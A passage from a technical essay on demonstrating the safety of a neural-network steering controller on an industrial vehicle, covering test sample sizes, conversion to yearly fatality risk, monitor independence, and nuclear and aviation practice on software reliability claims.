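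The amount of testing is manageable in simulation. If one delivery takes a second to simulate, 138,000 runs take about 38 hours on one processor, and 13.8 million take about four hours on a thousand. A single physical vehicle running without a break, at five minutes a delivery, would need 16 months for 138,000 runs and 131 years for 13.8 million. A company that wants an ε of one in a million for a single machine will almost certainly have to rely on a simulator.

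More runs also cannot push a bound below the true failure rate. In the 2026 comparison, ten times as many test runs reduced the holdout bound by only a factor of three. The bound from 15,000 runs was 0.0073. It would have been 0.0014 with no violations, so the fitted sets must have missed some of the oscillator's behaviour. With the conformal methods, a smaller ε also requires a margin close to the largest error recorded, and that margin enlarges the computed set at every step. Eventually the set overlaps a work zone and the result is inconclusive, as it often is with sound bounds.

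### What every result depends on

Each of these bounds is conditional on the distribution the engineer sampled, the simulator or dataset that supplied the runs, the time horizon, and the exact controller tested.

The sampled distribution is often chosen for convenience. In several experiments, the researchers drew starting states uniformly from a small box, but a working vehicle may start most of its deliveries from one corner of the loading bay. Huang and colleagues measured what can happen outside the sampled distribution by changing both the starting states and the inputs. The sets from two simpler methods, which calibrate the reachable set directly on recorded states, then contained only 66.7 and 11.3 per cent of runs instead of the intended 95. The sets from their own method still contained practically all runs, because it calibrates the model's prediction error, which depends much less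 on how the system is operated. However, these sets had about six times the volume.

All the experiments in the table used simulated data, so their bounds apply to the simulators. The racing-car model assumes the tyres never slip, and Ma and colleagues assume the controller observes the machine's state perfectly. Runs recorded on a real vehicle would avoid such assumptions, but the bound would apply only to the conditions during the recording, such as a dry floor in summer.

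The bound covers the vehicle's operation only up to the horizon. If a delivery takes five minutes and the claim covers five seconds, the delivery contains sixty such periods, and its failure probability could be as high as 60ε. Even that figure assumes that the bound holds for each period. The vehicle begins the second period in whatever state the first one left it, and the engineer may never have sampled that state as a starting state.

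Finally, the controller must stay fixed. Geng and colleagues assume a known, fixed controller and collect all their data with it running. If testing reveals a failure and the company retrains the network to remove it, the earlier runs came from a different controller. The procedure in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* adds the failed scenarios to the training set and optimises the controller again, so it then restarts verification from scratch. A vehicle that kept learning on the site would need a new test after every update.

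## From failures per manoeuvre to deaths per year

A probabilistic reachability claim limits how often the site vehicle enters a work zone, while HSE's limits concern how often somebody dies. An engineer can connect the two by multiplying the violation probability ε by the number of manoeuvres in a year and by the chance of everything else that has to go wrong:

yearly risk of death = manoeuvres per year × ε × P(person present) × P(independent protection fails) × P(death on contact).

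Suppose the vehicle passes the loader's work zone 4,000 times a year, about sixteen times a shift, and each pass counts as one manoeuvre.

| Factor | Value | Running product, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres per year | 4,000 | 4,000 manoeuvres |
| Vehicle enters the work zone (ε) | 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 entries |
| Loader is there | 0.05 | 0.02 entries with the loader present |
| Emergency stop fails | 0.01 | 0.0002 collisions |
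| Collision kills the loader | 0.5 | 0.0001 deaths |

The loader's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. This is within the tolerable region for a worker, so the company must still show that the risk is ALARP. For a member of the public, it would be at the upper limit of that region. Without the emergency stop, the risk would be 1 in 100, ten times the limit for workers. To reach the broadly acceptable level by improving the network alone, the company would need ε = 10⁻⁶, and therefore about a hundred times as many failure-free runs.

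The other four factors happen to multiply to 1, so the yearly risk here equals ε, compared with 10ε under the rougher assumptions used earlier.

Chemical engineers call this kind of calculation a layers of protection analysis. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, investigators recommended that industry use commonly agreed methods to decide how reliable its protective systems must be. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* examined the calculations for overfilled fuel tanks.

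The multiplication is valid only if each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. The loader may spend only 5 per cent of the shift in the work zone, but if they walk there to meet the vehicle, they may be present for half of its entries. The risk would then be 1 in 1,000, which is the limit for workers. Likewise, the chance that a collision is fatal must be the chance at full speed, because the vehicle has already failed to stop.

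### When the stop fails with the network

Testing the network and the emergency stop separately takes far fewer runs than testing them together. At β = 10⁻⁶, the company needs 138,000 clean runs to show that the network enters a work zone at most once in 10,000 manoeuvres, and 1,375 clean trials to show that the stop fails at most once in 100. It would need 13.8 million clean runs to demonstrate the combined figure of one in a million directly.

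Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this shortcut "illusory", because the share of dangerous situations a monitor catches depends on the controller it monitors. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. A separate safety monitor, built without machine learning, detected obstacles with a laser scanner and applied the brakes. They ran every version through 2,400 test scenarios, then replayed each run to see whether the monitor would have prevented any crash.

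In normal traffic without the monitor, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.29 times. The monitor prevented 76 per cent of the second version's crashes but only 57 per cent of the fifth's, so with it on, the two crashed about equally often. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often with it. An engineer who measured the monitor's performance on the second version and assumed it would be the same on the fifth would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39 per cent.

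These cars were far worse than anything a company would sell, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common. But the mechanism is simple enough to arise elsewhere. Suppose nine-tenths of the site vehicle's entries happen in clear air, where the stop fails once in 100. The rest happen in dust that also confuses the stop's scanner, so the stop fails half the time. Overall, the stop fails in 5.9 per cent of entries, and the loader's risk is about 1 in 1,700 a year. Retraining the network then removes nine-tenths of the clear-air entries but none of those in dust. This cuts ε by 81 per cent but the loader's risk by only 14 per cent, because the stop now fails in 27 per cent of the remaining entries.

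The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 addresses part of this problem. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), it requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. Engineers must look for and remove any causes that could disable both, and any failures that could spread from one to the other. They may then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, provided the monitor meets the standard they would otherwise have applied to the component.

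*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves a related result, that a safety layer using the outputs of neural networks keeps its guarantee if those outputs come from functions independent of the one the layer protects. An emergency stop that relied on the steering network's own position estimate would not meet this condition, because the error that sent the vehicle into a work zone would also make the stop register the vehicle as still outside it.

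Separate equipment doesn't guarantee independent failures, as the dust example shows. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) consider two cameras that each miss 15 per cent of vehicles. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same vehicle about 2 per cent of the time, but the real figure depends on conditions such as the weather and the time of day.

The company could instead test the stop on entries that the current network makes, but with ε = 10⁻⁴ it would take about 13.8 million runs to collect 1,375 entries, so the reduction in runs from testing separately would be lost. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes importance sampling, which can recover some of that reduction. Engineers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then weight the results by the cases' real frequency.

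### Failures on successive manoeuvres

Multiplying ε by 4,000 does not require the manoeuvres to be independent, because expected failures add up either way. If the vehicle strays mainly on wet days, its entries will come in clusters, but the yearly total will be the same on average. The loader's risk may be lower than the formula gives if the company takes the vehicle out of service after the first entry.

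Independence matters much more for the test that produced ε. Suppose that 1 per cent of days are wet, and that on those days the vehicle enters a work zone on one manoeuvre in ten. The average ε is then at least 10⁻³, ten times what the company claims. If the 138,000 test runs replay floor conditions from only 50 days, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of those days was wet, and further runs from the same days would not change that. If none was wet, the network could easily pass a test that was supposed to give an unsafe network at most a one in a million chance of passing.

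*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts independence as a reasonable assumption for some systems, such as one that acts rarely and returns to the same state each time. It finds at least some reason to doubt independence in many other cases, and suggests that assessors consider whether a long series of successes is correlated. A delivery vehicle falls between these cases. It can start each manoeuvre from a standstill, but the floor, light and tyre wear carry over from the last one.

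### One network in many vehicles

Selling more vehicles does not change the risk to any one loader, but it can change how many people die together. Suppose a manufacturer installs the same network in 10,000 vehicles, each of which exposes one loader to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year. The expected number of deaths is one a year. If the causes at different sites are unrelated, fifty deaths in one year will practically never happen.

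Now suppose all the risk comes from software updates. Once in a hundred years, on average, a bad update reaches every vehicle and gives each loader a 1 in 100 chance of dying before anyone withdraws it. Each loader's risk is still 1 in 10,000 a year and the average toll is still one death a year, but the deaths now come about a hundred at a time. The conversion formula gives the same answer in both cases.

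If a chemical plant killed that many people in a single accident once in a hundred years, its risk would be fifty times HSE's limit for 50-death accidents. That limit does not apply to separate accidents, but HSE's guidance on major hazards requires decisions to consider societal concerns as well as individual risk. A regulator could therefore object to the fleet even if every site passed on its own.

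Manufacturers can reduce this danger by introducing updates gradually, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest for learned components, whose changes are hard to assess in advance. If 100 vehicles ran a new version for a month, they would complete about 33,000 manoeuvres. With no entries, that would support an ε of 9 × 10⁻⁵ at 95 per cent confidence, although a trial in July would provide no evidence about performance in frost. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that several versions may then be in service at once, and that the manufacturer has to make sure they interact safely.

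A large fleet also provides evidence that a single site could not. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the 10,000 vehicles would enter work zones about sixteen times each working day, nearly always without hurting anyone. A manufacturer that recorded these entries would probably notice a tenfold increase within a day, long before it appeared in the accident figures.

### Sharing out the risk

The loader also works near forklift trucks, stacked loads and electrical equipment, and HSE's individual limit applies to the combined risk from all of these and the vehicle. If the vehicle alone exposed a member of the public to risk at the limit, the rest of the site could add no risk to that person without exceeding it. The vehicle can also enter a work zone because its brakes fail or its map is out of date. An assessor who compared each cause separately with the full limit could approve ten causes whose combined risk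 was ten times the limit.

The company therefore has to give each component a share of the allowed risk. Suppose it wants to keep the loader's total risk at 1 in 10,000 a year and allows a tenth of that for steering errors. It can reduce ε to 10⁻⁵, or keep ε at 10⁻⁴ and make the stop ten times as reliable. If the network and the stop fail independently, the second option needs about 13,800 clean trials of the stop, compared with 1.38 million runs of the network for the first.

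Aircraft designers often make the same choice. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a typical arrangement in which a simple monitor must meet the strictest assurance level, A, while the complex function it checks need only meet level C.

A company could go further and give the network no credit, as IEC 61508 allows. It would then have to assume that the vehicle might enter the work zone on every manoeuvre. To keep the loader's risk from steering errors at 1 in 10,000, the stop could fail at most once in a million demands. Crediting even a loose bound of ε = 0.01 would relax that to once in 10,000. This is a good argument for partial credit, since the requirement on the stop becomes achievable without most of the safety case depending on the bound.

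The shares are design decisions with no legal force of their own, so meeting the network's target does not fulfil the ALARP duty.

### From a system target to a neural network

Dong and colleagues set out a method for deriving such a share and checking that a neural network meets it. Their main case study was an underwater vehicle that inspects objects such as pipelines and power cables and uses a network to recognise what its cameras see. They began with a hazard and operability study, in which specialists apply guide words such as "too late" and "wrong value" to a system's data flows and ask what each deviation could cause. In one chain of events, the network would misclassify an object and the vehicle would end up too close to the equipment it was inspecting.

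Engineers combine these chains in a fault tree. They add the probabilities of several failures when any one of them is enough to cause the next event, which is accurate if the failures are rare. They multiply the probabilities when all the failures have to happen together, provided the failures are independent. They can also start from a tolerable risk for the whole system and try different values for the components until the total is within it. The value they settle on for misclassification becomes the network's target.

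Dong and colleagues' case study shows how to derive a target but does not arrive at one, because they did not put a number on the tolerable risk. They proposed using the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but warned that the data might not exist and urged the industry to start collecting it.

To estimate how often a network fails, they extended a model from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. The model divides the possible inputs into small cells and computes

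λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where λ is the probability of misclassifying a random input, Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The Opᵢ together make up the operational profile. The λᵢ measure local robustness, meaning how reliably the network gives the right answer for inputs that differ only slightly.

Zhao and colleagues' demonstration used a network that sorted points on a square into classes. They divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, using the distance between points with different labels to make each cell small enough that it should contain only one class. They estimated the operational profile by smoothing the collected points into a continuous density. To estimate each λᵢ, they drew random points in the cell and counted the network's mistakes. They took the correct label from the data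 points inside the cell, or from the network's own majority vote if the cell had no data. If a cell contained more than one class, they counted every answer as wrong.

| Measure for the demonstration | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 1.80 per cent |
| Average over cells, all weighted equally | 0.30 per cent |
| Average weighted by operational profile | 0.49 per cent |

Weighting raised the estimate because the network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between classes, where the data were also densest. Dong and colleagues report a 97.5 per cent upper confidence bound barely higher than the weighted estimate. That bound follows from their formula only if the figure they list as a variance, 0.000004, is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.88 per cent.

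The gap between the weighted estimate and the ordinary test result is more worrying. If the test points came from the operational profile, both figures estimate the same probability, yet one is nearly four times the other. The majority vote may be partly responsible, because it counts a cell as correct if the network gets it consistently wrong. A certifier should probably not accept the lower figure without an explanation. On a medical decision tree with eleven inputs, the method's estimate did agree with the estimate from 100,000 plain random samples.

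Images have too many dimensions to divide into cells. Dong and colleagues compressed each one to as few as eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested small random disturbances around a sample of the images. On a standard set of small photographs, they estimated a 32 per cent chance of misclassification. Training the network on deliberately disturbed images reduced the estimate to 10 per cent but raised the error rate on ordinary test images from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent. Whether the retrained network is more reliable depends on whether a real camera produces disturbances like the artificial ones.

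The same training lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle in a simulated tank with six kinds of object. On a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, the training cut a standard accuracy score from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers warned that a loss this large could make the robot less reliable.

The weighted sum also works for a learned controller if each cell is a type of situation and λᵢ is the chance of entering a work zone from that type of situation. The figures below for the site vehicle are invented.

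| Situation | Share of manoeuvres | Chance of entry | Contribution to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 90 per cent | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Wet floor | 9 per cent | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |
| Low sun in the camera | 1 per cent | 0.008 | 0.00008 |

The total is just under 10⁻⁴, and low sun accounts for 82 per cent of it. A blind on one window might therefore reduce the loader's risk more than months of retraining would. At a site where low sun affects 3 per cent of manoeuvres and the floor is dry for 88 per cent, the same network would have an ε of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴.

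*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to language models, using operational profiles. One model in that study scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. Zhao notes that changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed the model's estimated reliability.

*More Agents, More Reliable* (2026) calculates failure rates for groups of AI agents that decide by majority vote, including failures that affect several agents at once. These shared failures can account for most of the group's failure rate. If three agents each fail independently once in 100 times, a majority fails about 3 times in 10,000. If a tenth of each agent's failures affect all three together, that rises to about 12 times in 10,000. Three copies of one steering network that shared a camera would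 probably do worse still.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a small rocket-landing network responds safely to a tilt. These bounds cover a single response, so an engineer would still need reachability analysis to derive a failure rate per landing. Zhao adds that any target for a learned component must account for the system's safeguards, its ability to recover and the dependencies between its parts. He proposes a research programme that would combine these for language models, and says it still needs to be validated.

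## Whether a design fault in software can be given a probability

Multiplying ε by 4,000 manoeuvres a year treats the steering network as something that fails at random. Many engineers object to this because the network is a fixed calculation that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. A systematic fault will make it fail every time the triggering condition occurs, and without such a fault it will never fail. These engineers consider a failure rate for software a category error, because the concept was developed for parts that wear out.

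*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised Britain's nuclear regulator, answers the objection. It explains that the word "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, not when the next failure will occur. The timing depends on which situations the program meets, which nobody can predict with certainty.

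Suppose the network steers into the work zone whenever the sun is between 11 and 12 degrees above the horizon and shining into the camera. The fault is deterministic, but if those conditions hold on one manoeuvre in 10,000, a randomly chosen manoeuvre fails with probability 10⁻⁴. This probability is the earlier weighted sum over situations, except that the chance of entry in each situation is now either 0 or 1, so all the randomness comes from the operational profile.

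The resulting rate still differs from a hardware rate. Two brakes that each fail independently on one stop in 1,000 will fail together on one in a million, but two copies of the network that receive the same camera image will fail together every time. An engineer can also look up the failure rate of a standard relay, because relays of one type age in similar ways, but the faults in one network are poor evidence about the faults in another. The objection is therefore a good reason not to borrow a failure rate from other products, but it doesn't count against measuring one for this network in this use.

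Littlewood and colleagues pointed out the further difficulty that engineers may be wrong about which situations are possible. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4 and failed when its launch produced conditions the software was not designed for. Tests drawn from Ariane 4 launches would have missed the problem, however many were run.

They also advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems, because the networks can behave unpredictably and are hard to validate. But their argument for probability doesn't depend on how the software was produced. Dong and colleagues argue that machine learning makes probabilistic claims more necessary, because its behaviour looks less deterministic to assessors.

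### Why aviation gives software no failure rate

Civil aviation avoids assigning a probability to software design faults. DO-178C (2011), the airborne software standard that American and European regulators recognise, assigns each piece of software a level according to how serious its failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. The manufacturer must then meet objectives for planning, reviewing, tracing and testing the software, with more objectives at higher levels.

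Under DO-178C, developing software to a given level does not imply any failure rate, so the manufacturer cannot enter one in the aircraft's safety assessment as it would for a pump. The standard also offers no guidance on models that predict software reliability, because its drafters did not trust the available methods. The previous edition, DO-178B, took the same position in 1992. An older circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, gave as a reason that nobody can feasibly assess the number or kind of errors that remain after development and testing.

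The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour still applies to each catastrophic failure condition, but nobody calculates the software's share of it. Littlewood and colleagues discussed this with Boeing, whose 777 had about 250,000 lines of code in its primary flight computers. Boeing had considered writing several different versions of the software but decided on one, so a single fault could affect every channel. The researchers understood Boeing's representatives to believe that critical software should have a failure rate of zero, and that verification should provide a non-statistical argument that it does.

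Aviation's record partly supports its method. By 1998 some software had run for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. But Littlewood and colleagues found no independent evidence that the standard's objectives were necessary or sufficient for safe software. They also stressed that confidence in software after years of service is very different from confidence when a regulator has to decide whether to accept it.

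Aviation's method suits learned controllers badly. Reviewers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but a trained network has no such lines. They also check that tests exercise every branch of the code. A network performs much the same multiplications for every input, so a few test runs could exercise nearly all its code and reveal almost nothing about how it steers. A company that copied aviation would give up its statistical evidence and have little process evidence to replace it.

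### Sizewell B

The computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that a minister told Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

The plant's risk assessment required the primary system to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and the secondary system, built from simple wired hardware, on no more than one in 10,000. In the same year, the inspectorate judged that software which passed a demanding special procedure could support a claim of about one failure in 10,000 demands. It considered one in 100,000 impracticable to demonstrate with the techniques of the time. The primary system's requirement was therefore about ten times less strict than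 the strictest claim the inspectorate would accept for software.

Much of the evidence for that figure was qualitative. Nuclear Electric's own evaluations took an effort comparable to the developer's, and it analysed the code extensively with software tools. Engineers also tested the system as a whole. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme that used a representative set of the equipment and a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The harness fed the system simulated reactor faults, and each test took about five minutes.

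| Claim, at 99 per cent confidence | Failure-free tests needed | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 demands | 4,600 | 16 days |
| One failure in 10,000 demands | 46,000 | 160 days |

The inspectorate held that no dynamic test was yet well enough proven to settle a numerical claim, so it relied mostly on the qualitative evidence. Littlewood and colleagues were more favourable to testing, and wanted every safety case for a reactor protection system to include a measurement of software reliability among its evidence.

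Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities gives a combined probability of 10⁻⁷. The multiplication relied on the secondary system being simple hardware, which was unlikely to share a design fault with the software. For two software systems, Littlewood and colleagues suggested assuming that the pair is little more than ten times as reliable as one system alone.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, later treated the doubt about independence as a probability in its own right. ("Pfd" is the probability of failure on demand.) Suppose each of two systems fails on one demand in 1,000, and an assessor is 90 per cent sure that they fail together no more often than independent systems would. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the second system might add nothing. The combined figure could then be as high as

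0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴.

A 10 per cent doubt has made the claim a hundred times weaker, and the result is close to the rule of thumb.

A regulator that declines to state a failure probability for software may still depend on one. In France, the state electricity company, EDF, persuaded the safety authority's technical advisers that nobody could produce a meaningful reliability figure for safety software, and neither side ran statistically representative tests. Yet EDF assumed a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for its computer-based systems, software included, when it studied how sensitive the plant's risk was to them. The French design also depended on a single computerised system for some rarer faults, and Littlewood and colleagues inferred that this system's failure probability had to be about 10⁻³.

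### What ONR accepts now

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, keeps the limit of 10⁻⁴ for any single computer-based safety system. ONR acknowledges that better software engineering might one day justify a lower figure. The limits for less important systems are looser.

| Importance of the system | Usual claim | Best claim | Failure-free tests for the best claim, at 99 per cent confidence |
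|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (highest) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 |
| Class 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 4,600 |
| Class 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 460 |

These figures are failures per demand for a system that acts only when something goes wrong, and dangerous failures per year for one that runs continuously. Any claim better than about 0.3 needs two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" shows that the developer followed good practice from the specification to the finished system. "Independent confidence-building" is a thorough examination of the finished product by people outside the supplier's team. Statistical testing can contribute to either, but ONR expects the case for the software to be mainly non-statistical.

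EDF Energy (2024) describes how a British nuclear operator does the testing. The operator counts failures by the same method the company would use for its vehicle, and uses a separate checker, called an oracle, to determine whether each response was correct.

ONR sets conditions on statistical testing that would be hard to meet for the steering network. The testing is valid only for systems that respond to demands, and every test must start with the system in an identical state. The network steers continuously. The company could call each manoeuvre a demand and reset the vehicle before every test, but an inspector might reasonably reply that the real vehicle is not reset between manoeuvres. The emergency stop fits the conditions much better because it acts only when the vehicle crosses a line.

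ε is a probability per manoeuvre, whereas ONR's figures are per year. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and 4,000 manoeuvres a year, the network enters the work zone 0.4 times a year. If ONR's guide applied to the site vehicle, this claim would not need the two kinds of evidence, because it is weaker than a claim of 0.3 failures a year. To reach ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ a year, the network would need ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 4,000 times smaller.

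Nuclear practice is unusually receptive to probabilistic claims about software. ONR compared industries in a research summary and found that only the space industry took a comparably advanced probabilistic approach to software. It also concluded that no single method could estimate software reliability accurately on its own.

The 2014 edition of ONR's safety assessment principles "highly recommended" statistical testing to demonstrate the numerical reliability of computer-based safety systems. The corresponding principle in the July 2026 draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), is less specific and calls for "appropriate measures" to manage the risk of systematic faults. It still includes good production and independent assessment, with more independence and more assessment for more ambitious claims, but mentions neither statistical testing nor a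 numerical limit. If a dutyholder cannot demonstrate enough reliability for one system, it may add a different one, so that the reliability required of each is lower.

This probably isn't a change of policy. ONR shortened the principles throughout and separated its main expectations from detailed guidance. The limit of 10⁻⁴ was already in the guide, which is due for review in December 2026. The draft also replaces "computer-based" with "programmable", mainly to include chips whose logic an engineer configures. A neural network running as software would fall under the principle too.

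Under another draft principle, inspectors should consider a system's novelty, its operating experience and any uncertainty about its performance before accepting a reliability claim. All three count against a new learned controller. ONR's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) still describes the maturity of AI technologies as low.

### How much reliability testing can show

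ONR's limit is far from aviation's target, and two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot close the gap. The formula for failure-free runs also works for hours of operation. To show with confidence 1−β that a system's constant failure rate is no higher than λ per hour, an engineer needs a failure-free test of

*T* = ln(1/β) / λ.

For λ = 10⁻⁹, *T* is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, at 99 per cent confidence, and still 79,000 years at 50 per cent.

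In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Its expected time to failure is ten billion hours, so testing it until it failed once would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also examined whether combining several independently written programs could avoid the problem, since each would need only moderate reliability. An engineer would have to show that the programs fail independently, and measuring how often they fail together takes as long as testing the combined system.

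Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after a successful test. If the observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after *t* hours without failure the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another year, and a system needs a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving a billion more. They also considered other evidence, including good development practice and experience with similar products, but did not find that it could make up so large a difference.

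Service experience doesn't show that software meets the target either. The fleet of 1,000 airliners described earlier accumulated 90 million hours in thirty years. If the software never failed, that record would support a claim, at 99 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is fifty times the target.

Simulation can greatly shorten testing. A simulator that runs a hundred times faster than real time on 10,000 processors would complete 4.6 billion hours in a little over six months. A submission to REF 2021, Britain's assessment of university research, describes a model by May and Chen that estimates reliability from software running on simulated hardware. This could allow very large numbers of tests to run at once, whereas Sizewell B's test harness had to wait five minutes for each.

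The main obstacle is therefore now the simulator's accuracy rather than computing time. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that occurs once in a million flight hours and always makes the software fail. The true failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target, and no amount of simulation will reveal it. To rule out such omissions by observation alone, the manufacturer would need the 4.6 billion hours of real flight that simulation was meant to avoid.

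The claim for the site vehicle is much easier to support. With a working emergency stop, its network needs an ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, and the company can run enough simulated manoeuvres to test this in hours or days. The simulator can also be far less complete. An omission that causes one failure in 10 million manoeuvres would invalidate an aviation claim but make little difference to a claim of one in 10,000.

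### The probability of perfection

An assessor can also get past the limit by estimating the chance that a program will never fail, rather than how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this idea in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They call a program perfect if it would never fail, however long anyone used it. The opening objection, that software either contains a fault or does not, is correct here. But an assessor who does not know which can still give a probability that the program is perfect, as one can give a probability of heads for a coin that has landed out of sight.

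Their main result concerns two protective systems, one complicated and the other simple enough to be possibly perfect. On the site vehicle, these could be the steering network and the logic of the emergency stop. Suppose the network enters the work zone on one manoeuvre in 10,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the stop's logic is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect stop fails every time the network does. The probability that both fail on a random manoeuvre is then at most

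10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

The two probabilities can be multiplied here even though nobody has shown that the two systems fail independently. Whether the network fails depends on which manoeuvre comes up, while any fault in the stop's logic depends on what its engineers did before the vehicle moved. Once both probabilities are known, neither event changes the probability of the other.

However, the stop has to be one that could plausibly be perfect. The version whose scanner failed in dust would not qualify, because its engineers could find out that it fails there. Ordinary hardware breakdowns also need separate treatment, because a broken brake will not work even if the logic is perfect.

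In practice, both probabilities are only an assessor's estimates, and a single mistake could undermine them together. If the company gave both teams the wrong map of the work zones, the network would steer into a zone and the stop would let it. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability *C* for the case in which the assessor is completely wrong about both systems. The bound becomes

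*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂,

where *p*₁ is the network's failure probability and *p*₂ is the chance that the stop is imperfect. With *C* = 10⁻⁵, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the simple product. A very small doubt about a shared mistake can therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### Combining a proof with tests

Even a formal proof, the strongest evidence for perfection, does not raise the probability of perfection to 1. The proof may concern a model that differs from the real machine, the specification may be wrong, or the checking software may have a fault. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found altered images that fooled neural networks, although verification software had declared the networks safe from such alterations. The proofs assumed exact arithmetic, but the networks ran on a computer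 that rounds numbers.

Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a proof about the steering network holds for the real vehicle. That confidence alone leaves a 1 per cent chance that the proof does not hold, in which case the assessor knows nothing about the network and it might fail on every manoeuvre. Failure on every manoeuvre is far-fetched, and a morning of testing would rule it out. Conservative Bayesian inference expresses this reasoning as a calculation.

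Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which here would state how likely the assessor considers each possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend a prior that detailed. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask assessors to state only some of their beliefs, then find the least favourable prior consistent with them. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) apply this approach to the belief that a program is free of faults.

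Let θ be the assessor's probability that the network is perfect, and let *q* be its failure probability if it is not. After *n* manoeuvres without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is

(1 − θ) *q* (1 − *q*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

The assessor does not know *q*, so the method uses whichever value makes the result largest. A tiny *q* makes failure unlikely on the next manoeuvre, while a large *q* would almost certainly have caused a failure already. When θ is high, the worst value is close to 1/*n*. The results for the 138,000 clean runs the company needed earlier are as follows.

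| Belief that the network is perfect, before testing | Worst-case chance of failure on the next manoeuvre, after 138,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| None | No useful bound |
| 10 per cent | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 per cent | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90 per cent | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99 per cent | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

These figures are average probabilities, so they are not directly comparable with the bound of 10⁻⁴ at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶ that the same runs support. They do show how much the proof and the tests strengthen each other. The proof alone left a worst case of one in 100, and adding the tests reduces it to less than one in 30 million. The runs must still represent real manoeuvres, because tests in a simulator that shares an error in the proof's model would not reveal that error.

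The approach may also explain aviation's practice. A failure condition exactly at the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour had about a 9 per cent chance of occurring during the airliner fleet's lifetime. Software with a 91 per cent chance of being perfect is no more likely than that to fail, however long the fleet flies. Rushby has suggested reading aviation's software levels as grounds for believing that the software is perfect, rather than as a failure rate that nobody could measure. The two claims are not equivalent early on, though, because imperfect software might fail in its first week of service.

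The weak point is θ, because supporting a figure of 99 per cent from experience, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 comparable proofs, none of them later found wrong. I know of no such record for neural-network controllers, so the figure would rest mostly on judgement. Most assessors would probably choose a low θ for a network without a proof, since large networks usually fail on some inputs.

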